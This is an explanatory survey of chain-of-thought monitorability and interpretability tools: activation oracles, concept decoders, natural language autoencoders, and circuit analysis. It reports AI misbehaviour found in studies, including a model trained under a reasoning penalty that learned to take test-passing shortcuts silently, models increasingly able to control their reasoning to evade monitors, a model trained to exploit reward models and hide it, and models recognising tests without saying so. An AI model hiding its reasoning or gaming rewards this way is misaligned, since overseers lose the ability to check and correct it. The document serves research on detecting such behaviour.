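In October 2026 Google described a training mistake that had made a model's reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave it as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers often penalize reward hacking, or getting a high reward through an unintended shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Here the penalty accidentally applied to the chain of thought too.

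A made-up example shows how such a penalty can backfire. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. If the grader subtracts 0.5 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the average rewards are as follows.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem honestly | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and writes about it | 0.5 |
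| Takes the shortcut without writing about it | 1.0 |

The penalty was supposed to discourage shortcuts, but the model now earns the most reward by taking one without mentioning it in the chain of thought. If the model ever happens to do this during training, reinforcement learning will make it more likely to do it again.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model discussed shortcuts less openly, with terms related to hacking becoming 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

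If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 801 of them, down from 888, and taken about 459 silently, up from 112. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

In a similar Google run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a production model.

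The mistake shows how easily someone can damage a tool that exists as a by-product. The penalty was an ordinary attempt to make a model solve problems properly, and nobody intended to make its reasoning less informative. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's explicit policy is now to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and the company urges other developers to preserve readable reasoning.

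Such a policy rules out direct pressure on the text, but OpenAI's 2025 post describes indirect pressures that remain. A limit on the length of reasoning rewards a model for writing less, and a model may get higher rewards by avoiding lines of thought that tend to lead to bad outcomes.

### Reasoning that moves into activations

Improving a model's performance can also remove the value of reading its chain of thought, because the model may no longer need the text to reach its answer, as with the third model in the arithmetic example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, moved partly in that direction. Its system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning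 task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model.

Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that feeds information from a later layer back to an earlier one before the model writes a token. A model that runs through its 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, and it needs less memory, which makes it cheaper to run. But the loop also lets the model send results back to its lower layers without writing them down.

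It is disputed how much recurrent depth contributes to Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* reports, but doubts, OpenAI's position that the loss of monitorability is mostly or entirely unrelated to recurrent depth. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does getting better at predicting text. Reasoning could therefore move into activations even if nobody changed the architecture.

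The same study examined how well models can control what appears in their reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had found that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk yet, partly because it declined with longer reasoning and with further training after the initial stage. Astra is much better at it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, although it acknowledged that both of its measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability.

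That is a less hopeful view of reinforcement learning than OpenAI's 2025 results supported. The two findings are compatible, because a model can learn to control its reasoning without doing so in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the worrying results for Astra came largely from tests that instructed it to evade monitoring, and that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text. But the decline has continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version was better at evading monitors in some tests, though monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

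The problem extends beyond OpenAI and recurrent depth. Cheng points out that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew because the benchmark didn't exist when the model came out. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring when it has an incentive to, but its performance on hard tasks suffers. This is what one would expect if the model still needs to write out its reasoning for hard tasks.

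For now, the chain of thought remains valuable. Much of what investigators know about an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, comes from the agents' chains of thought. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* reports that Pachocki has said OpenAI will hold back scaling if its ability to monitor alignment falls below a certain level.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who led the 2025 position paper, wanted more than that. By 2026 both worked at OpenAI, where they and their colleague Jasmine Wang pushed for industry-wide commitments to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. They dispute this, and Korbak believes he was dismissed for his safety warnings. In an open letter, they argued that companies that rely on monitorability for safety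 should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.

Such a commitment would mean giving up some performance, or spending more to get it, to keep something that originally required neither. OpenAI has also said that Astra's results show the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. It is studying activation monitoring as one option, since any reasoning a model doesn't write down has to take place in its activations.

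## Language models trained to describe activations

Training another language model to describe a model's activations is a more direct way to find reasoning that the model leaves out of its chain of thought. Safety and interpretability researchers built the best-known tools of this kind, largely from components developed in capabilities research.

In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about activations, a task they called LatentQA. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. The questions were about the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. If the prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, the researchers know the right answer to a question about the model's tone.

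### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such a model on a wider range of tasks, hoping that it would learn to answer almost any question about an activation. The oracle starts as a copy of the target model, the one under study. To use it, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the target model on a text and record activations at one layer.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with the layer's number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
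3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The addition follows the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation, v is the recorded one, and the bars mean length. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the oracle continues with (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). The rescaling lets it accept activations of any size.

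The training set had one million examples.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The tokens just before or after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, to questions about sentiment, verb tense, truth and so on |
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answers about the target model's instructions |

Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as their text allows. With 400,000 examples in total, a training mixture that included context prediction did better on most tests than one that left it out, and the full mixture of one million examples did best. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

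The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In one test, called Taboo, 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a version of Llama 3.3 70B follows coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method, but a cleverly worded prompt revealed them more often than the oracle did. Across four such tests, the oracle matched or beat every earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, so they had to generalize considerably to work on the fine-tuned versions.

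Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. An oracle may also make an inference that the target model did not. In Anthropic's example, the user is Irish, and the target model may represent several clues to this without combining them. The oracle is itself a capable language model, so it might combine the clues and report that the target model takes the user to be Irish. A linear probe is much less able to do this because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

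### An outside test and a better oracle

In March 2026 Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda reported that the oracles, which others had built, were hard to use. They asked an oracle about Qwen3 32B as that model worked through mathematics, physics and logic problems. A language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's 77 answers vague or generic. Other answers were specific but invented. When asked which number the model was about to give as the answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept naming 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369.

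They were also concerned about text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby words from an activation and bases its answer on them. Such an answer may be correct, but anyone with the transcript could have given it. To test for this, they collected matching phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's solutions to complete problems and to problems that lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. That suggests it was relying on the words, although the activations at those tokens may not have encoded the difference between the problems. The oracle did better when the team steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, and it detected the change before it was visible in the text.

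Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, set out to fix these problems in June, with Karvonen and Nanda as mentors. They made four changes:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's chains of thought in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer them from the first part's activations.
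- The oracle practised context prediction on text that the target model had written, instead of web pages.
- It received activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
- The team doubled the strength of the added activations.

On Bauer and colleagues' new benchmark, where 0 means guessing, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions accounted for the largest part of the increase. Answers also became more specific. Errors are easier to detect in specific answers, and after the team adjusted for this, the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The team still calls the gains in capability marginal and says that reading the chain of thought can be just as informative in many settings.

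They also think the March test was partly unfair. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, which makes their accuracy look like guessing. In one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, but ranking the cases by how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" put a sycophantic case above an ordinary one 83% of the time. The tendency to answer "No" can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli's team also ranked cases in its sycophancy test and got only 60%, though with a different setup.

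A simple safeguard is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. On Taboo, a single answer based on one token was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but this excluded four fifths of the cases.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

An oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues at Transluce (2025) tried to make the answers checkable by forcing the information through a short list of concepts. Jacob Steinhardt, also at Transluce, argues in *Scalable end to end interpretability* that researchers should train AI assistants to do interpretability in a form people can still use.

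The design pairs an encoder with a decoder. The encoder holds 32,768 concept directions, measures how far each token's activation lies along every direction, and keeps the 16 concepts with the highest scores. The decoder, a copy of the target model with some extra trainable weights, receives only a question and those 16 concepts for each token. The encoder does not receive the question, so it must select concepts that would help answer many different questions.

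Training has two stages. In the first, the target model processes 32 tokens of a web page, the encoder compresses the model's activations for the last 16 into concepts, and the decoder uses these to predict the next 16 tokens. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the concepts are used to predict text instead of reconstructing the activations. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder learns to answer questions about what the target model assumes about a user, such as their job.

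Huang and colleagues tested the system on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. When a prompt disguised a request for dangerous instructions as a dream, the decoder identified what the model was about to do in 50% of cases, while every other method scored below 30%. In another test, they asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what the 9,950th prime number is, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it got the answer, the model tended to make up a calculation, while the decoder tended to mention the shortcut. But the short list loses information. On one kind of jailbreak, removing it and giving the decoder the full activations more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

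The list was most useful for checking surprising answers. Llama often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such cases. Concepts related to dates were among the most active over 90% of the time. Kevin Meng and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, so a causal test supports the explanation. The evidence is weaker for Llama's refusals of harmful requests, which usually cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. A concept described as covering legal contexts was active in 48 of 50 cases, but its description also covers full stops and references to future events, and nobody tested whether the concept affected the refusals.

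### Natural Language Autoencoders

Both designs need questions with known answers for at least part of their training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided that requirement at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two further copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and has to produce the original activation. Training minimizes the average of

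‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. It is an autoencoder whose middle layer is English text.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and a model has just written the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its activation at the end of the line is (0.6, 0.8). The verbalizer generates three candidate descriptions, and the results are made up for this example.

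| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A couplet whose next line will end in "rabbit" | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.08 |
| A couplet about an animal | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.40 |
| Some English text | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 |

Training makes the first description more likely because it has the smallest error. Ordinary gradient descent can't do this, because a small change in a weight doesn't produce a small change in a word. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the verbalizer, with the negative of the error as the reward, while gradient descent trains the reconstructor to turn the descriptions back into activations.

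The measure of success compares an NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. For example, if that guess had an average squared error of 0.8 and the NLA's was 0.24, the NLA would explain 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 70% of the variance. The real NLAs explained 60–80%.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions degenerated into garble while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these guesses from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this step, the reconstructions already explained 30–40% of the variance. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from this starting point. To check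 whether the finished descriptions contained a private code, the team paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The team also ran five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only a little. On classification, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model given the full text would probably score well on all five tests, so the results show that the descriptions contain real information, but not that anyone needs an NLA to get it.

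The reconstructor also allows causal tests. When Opus 4.6 was writing the carrot couplet, descriptions of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before it had written the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two resulting activations. "Mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, although the edit worked only about half the time.

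Adding anything about mice to a model's activations might make it write "mouse", so another experiment is more informative. A system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions of its activations so that even numbers were penalized. Steering with the resulting difference in activations produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction. The edit concerned the reward and didn't ask for an odd number, so it seems to have changed something that influences the choice. The model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the result did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

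### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one such prompt, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the prompt's most obvious cue, the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. It is hard to think of a question they could have asked an oracle that would have led them to these examples.

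In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and rigged its code-execution tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 in advance. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Attribution graphs, a separate method that traces influences between features, supported the finding that the model had calculated the answer early.

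The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports flagging 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% from real conversations. These percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled, so they are useful mainly for comparisons. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards representing a test and fell when they steered it away, as one would expect if the descriptions track something real. But in a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, they flagged fewer transcripts using the NLA than using the model's own written remarks, apparently because the sample missed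 the relevant passages.

In the last experiment, an AI agent had to discover the motive behind dozens of a model's habits without seeing its training data. The motive was known because Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, the model put chocolate into recipes because it had learned that reward models give those recipes higher scores. The agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. That is a large relative improvement, but a single investigation would still probably fail.

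### Descriptions that the activation does not support

NLA descriptions contain false details. Descriptions of the carrot couplet referred to a phrase, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often right than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. False claims did not become less common with training. In the made-up example, the verbalizer could add "from a Victorian children's book" to its best description without making the reconstruction worse, as long as the reconstructor ignored those words.

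Readers can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check its claims about the model's reasoning this way. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does.

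*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a natural language autoencoder whose training began with implausible guesses about what the model was thinking. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as the usual kind, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. So an autoencoder's descriptions may be plausible because Claude's initial guesses were plausible, and a good reconstruction score doesn't rule this out.

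*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a released natural language autoencoder could use its own reconstructor to distinguish true descriptions of activations from false ones. The true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a fluent description with a single false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance with 35 such comparisons.

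The descriptions also don't seem to help much with explaining ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that NLAs and similar tools did not improve predictions of whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's response, compared with predictions from the transcript alone. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases.

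The best evidence that NLAs can add something to the text comes from Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. The model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text under almost every wording of the questions. The activations therefore contained information that the model couldn't report directly. This advantage may not last as models improve, because Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

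Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method. Their version reads many layers at once and draws on earlier tokens, and a short final stage of training rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. Checkable claims became much more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, a problem similar to that of the first oracles. They also found that descriptions could become less useful for some tasks even as the reconstructions improved, so the reconstruction score isn't a reliable guide to when to stop training an NLA.

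NLAs also require a lot of compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic still uses NLAs in audits. During the training of Opus 4.8, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was sometimes reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output had mentioned.

### Do models explain themselves best?

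All three designs start from a copy of the target model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this improves the descriptions. The team fine-tuned several models to describe what directions inside Llama 3.1 8B, the target, respond to. They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the direction's activity, with 100 as a perfect correlation. On ordinary activations from web text, the copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 33.8, even after the team trained a conversion between the two Llama models' activations.

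The advantage seems to come from similarity between the models rather than special self-knowledge. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, did as well as the copy. On features from a sparse autoencoder, the 70B model with the conversion also matched it (45.2 against 45.1). Using a copy still saves training data. With less than 1% of the training examples, the copy reached 71% of its final score on one measure, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

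Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when models had to predict how overwriting an activation would change an answer. Qwen was exactly right about itself 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama predicting Qwen. Qwen still scored 60% when the activation was withheld, so much of this skill did not depend on reading it. When the researchers asked instead whether removing a hint would change an answer, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself, which suggests that a model's general ability can matter more than its similarity to the model it is explaining.

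The explainer also differs from the target it was copied from, since fine-tuning changes only the explainer. Li and colleagues therefore trained a model to describe a closely matched model, which is not quite the same as training a model to report on itself.

### Old parts and new choices

Most of the components of these methods came from outside interpretability research. The explainers are general-purpose language models, and their training to describe activations uses web text that others had collected for training such models. Most of the oracles, and the concept decoder's language model, use low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021 to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. Inserting activations at placeholder tokens resembles the way engineers connect language models to images, and Anthropic describes activations as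 another kind of input. The NLAs for open models are trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek developed to improve mathematical reasoning.

The researchers' own contribution was mostly deciding what to train for and how to test it. Capabilities researchers had no reason to rebuild an activation from an English description, hide the question from an encoder, or build models with secrets for auditors to practise finding. The people who developed these methods also had interpretability or safety in mind from the start. Karvonen did the oracle work in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the NLA method as an Anthropic fellow.

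Anthropic calls oracles "bitter lesson-compliant", meaning they should improve with more data and computing power rather than more human ingenuity. More capable language models may also help, but the evidence is limited so far. The NLA for Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran on three Claude models, but it had the worst reconstructions. Differences between the target models also make the scores hard to compare.

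Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design, called a Consistency Lens, in 2023, before the tool existed. A researcher named Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method around the time Anthropic did. By then, a capable model could write the initial descriptions, and reinforcement learning on language models had become routine, which may partly explain why two groups succeeded at about the same time.

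## Tools built on purpose to understand models, and what they borrowed

Natural language autoencoders are recent, so judging how much interpretability owes to other fields also requires looking at older tools that people made or adapted to understand models. Four of the most widely used are circuit analysis, the logit lens, activation patching and influence functions.

### Circuits in a vision model

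Researchers at OpenAI had used feature visualization to see what each neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) then examined how those neurons are connected. They interpreted the weights between neurons as steps in an algorithm and called a group of connected features a circuit.

One example is a neuron that detects curves at a particular angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Its input comes from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, each connected to it by a 5 × 5 grid of weights. When an earlier detector has the same angle, the positive weights in its grid form a curve, so the later neuron responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Earlier detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights and suppress the later neuron.

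To test this account, the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow the algorithm they had described, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. This is stronger evidence than a picture of what activates a neuron, because it shows the explanation is complete enough to reproduce most of the behaviour.

In another circuit, a neuron detects cars from windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition two years before Anthropic studied it in toy models.

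*Zoom In* compares interpretability work to the first microscopes and argues that the field should be a natural science whose claims experiments can refute. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit a weight. A forum post about the essay, also titled *Zoom In*, describes Olah's belief that machine learning should put "understanding first and foremost", as the natural sciences do. The essay's argument does not appeal to safety. It acknowledges the influence of Mordvintsev's early work on vision models, and it takes several of its tests from visual neuroscience and the idea of a recurring circuit "motif" from systems biology.

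### Induction heads

Olah later moved to Anthropic, where he and others looked for circuits in language models. Transformers move information between tokens using components called attention heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token so far and copies over a mixture of their information, mostly from those with the highest weights.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has already copied information about each token into the token after it, so "Dursley" carries a record that it followed "Mrs". The second head, called the induction head, uses that record to attend to "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. The rule works for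 any pair of tokens, including random ones. But in the opening of *Harry Potter*, models that had formed induction heads became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

The researchers wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the ability to predict text better after reading more of it. They measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads because the circuit needs two layers, never learned much from context.

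Both changes could have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers. The team therefore altered the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token. One-layer models then showed the jump, and deeper ones showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. But the team did not remove heads from its largest models, so the evidence for those was mainly correlational.

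*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing every induction head from three ready-made language models impaired their ability to learn artificial token sequences from context. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and found that the time an induction head takes to form grows roughly with the square of the context length.

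Unlike *Zoom In*, the 2022 paper opens by discussing safety. Olsson and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering models would help people deal with current safety problems and anticipate future ones. They also thought the sudden jump was relevant to safety, since a dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly.

### Attribution graphs

By 2025 Anthropic was tracing circuits made of learned features instead of neurons or whole heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and helps to reproduce the output of the MLPs from that layer onward. To explain how a model completed a particular prompt, a researcher then does the following:

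1. Run the model with the transcoder's features in place of its MLPs, adding back whatever the features fail to reproduce so that the output is exactly the same.
2. Hold the attention weights at their values from the original run.
3. Multiply each feature's activation by the weight that connects it to each later feature, which gives its contribution.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little effect on the answer.
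5. Change some features in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

With attention held fixed, the sum of the contributions to a feature determines how active it is. For example, a "say D" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say DAG" feature contributes 1 to it.

Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Their attribution graph for this completion had three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path ran through features for outputting that word's first letter in the right position, and all three met at features for outputting "DAG". "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. Their method doesn't explain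 this effect, because it traces what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it.

Without the corrections in step 1, the model using their largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest prompts, so the figure understates agreement on ordinary text. The corrections guarantee the right output but not the right mechanism, so step 5 is necessary. The results of step 5 generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. The graphs also remain hard to read. Removing weak parts cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

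Circuit tracing takes its features from sparse coding and its method for computing the connections between them from earlier work on transcoders by Dunefsky and colleagues. This method uses a backward pass like the one in backpropagation, with the non-linear steps held fixed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version for open-weight models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Circuit-Tracer* as a library for developers and other users. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended circuit tracing.

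### The logit lens

The logit lens requires no training and very little code. The independent blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describes it on a course page as the first attempt to interpret the internal workings of a model like GPT.

The largest version of GPT-2 represents each token as a vector of 1,600 numbers, which passes through 48 layers. At the end, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to the vectors from the middle layers to show what the model would predict if it stopped there.

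Suppose the vocabulary contains only "London" and "Paris", and each vector has two numbers, the score for "London" followed by the score for "Paris". After one layer, the vector for the prompt "The capital of France is" equals (2, 1), which gives "Paris" a probability of 27%. The next layer adds (0, 3), which changes the vector to (2, 4) and raises the probability to 88%.

The logit lens can work because each transformer layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so middle layers tend to use mostly the same coordinates as the last one. The lens would produce nonsense on a network that rotated its vectors at every layer, even though such a network could do the same computation.

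In the post, the lens was applied to the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "model with 175", the leading prediction in the middle layers was "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma (the correct word was "billion"). In many places the final prediction was already among the top candidates halfway through the layers. However, in one sentence that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" only in the last few layers, even though the repetition was plain from the text.

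Engineers took predictions from middle layers to save computing time, since a network that can answer easy questions early doesn't need to run its remaining layers. Such networks usually have extra output layers trained for the purpose, whereas the logit lens reuses the model's existing one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) classes the logit lens as an "early exiting technique", but the blog post that introduced the logit lens doesn't present it that way. It mentions a different precedent, the Universal Transformer, an architecture that can be seen as refining a guess step by step.

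The tuned lens paper found the logit lens unreliable on the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where it often gave implausible predictions. Different layers may represent the same feature differently, so the tuned lens applies a separate learned adjustment to each layer's activations before the output matrix. On one passage, the tuned lens showed interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo before layer 21, while the logit lens did not. The original logit lens blog post had warned that activations probably contain other information that doesn't appear in next-token predictions.

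The post's author was mainly curious about how GPT works, and speculated that the finding might lead to a better way of generating text, which would improve capabilities. The post doesn't mention safety.

### Activation patching

The logit lens shows a prediction forming but not which components are responsible. Activation patching tests a component's role by copying its activation from one run of a model into another. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for working out how a treatment has its effect. For example, a drug might cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. The drug then has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect one through the aspirin. The paper treats a neuron or attention head as the intermediate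 step, like the aspirin in this example.

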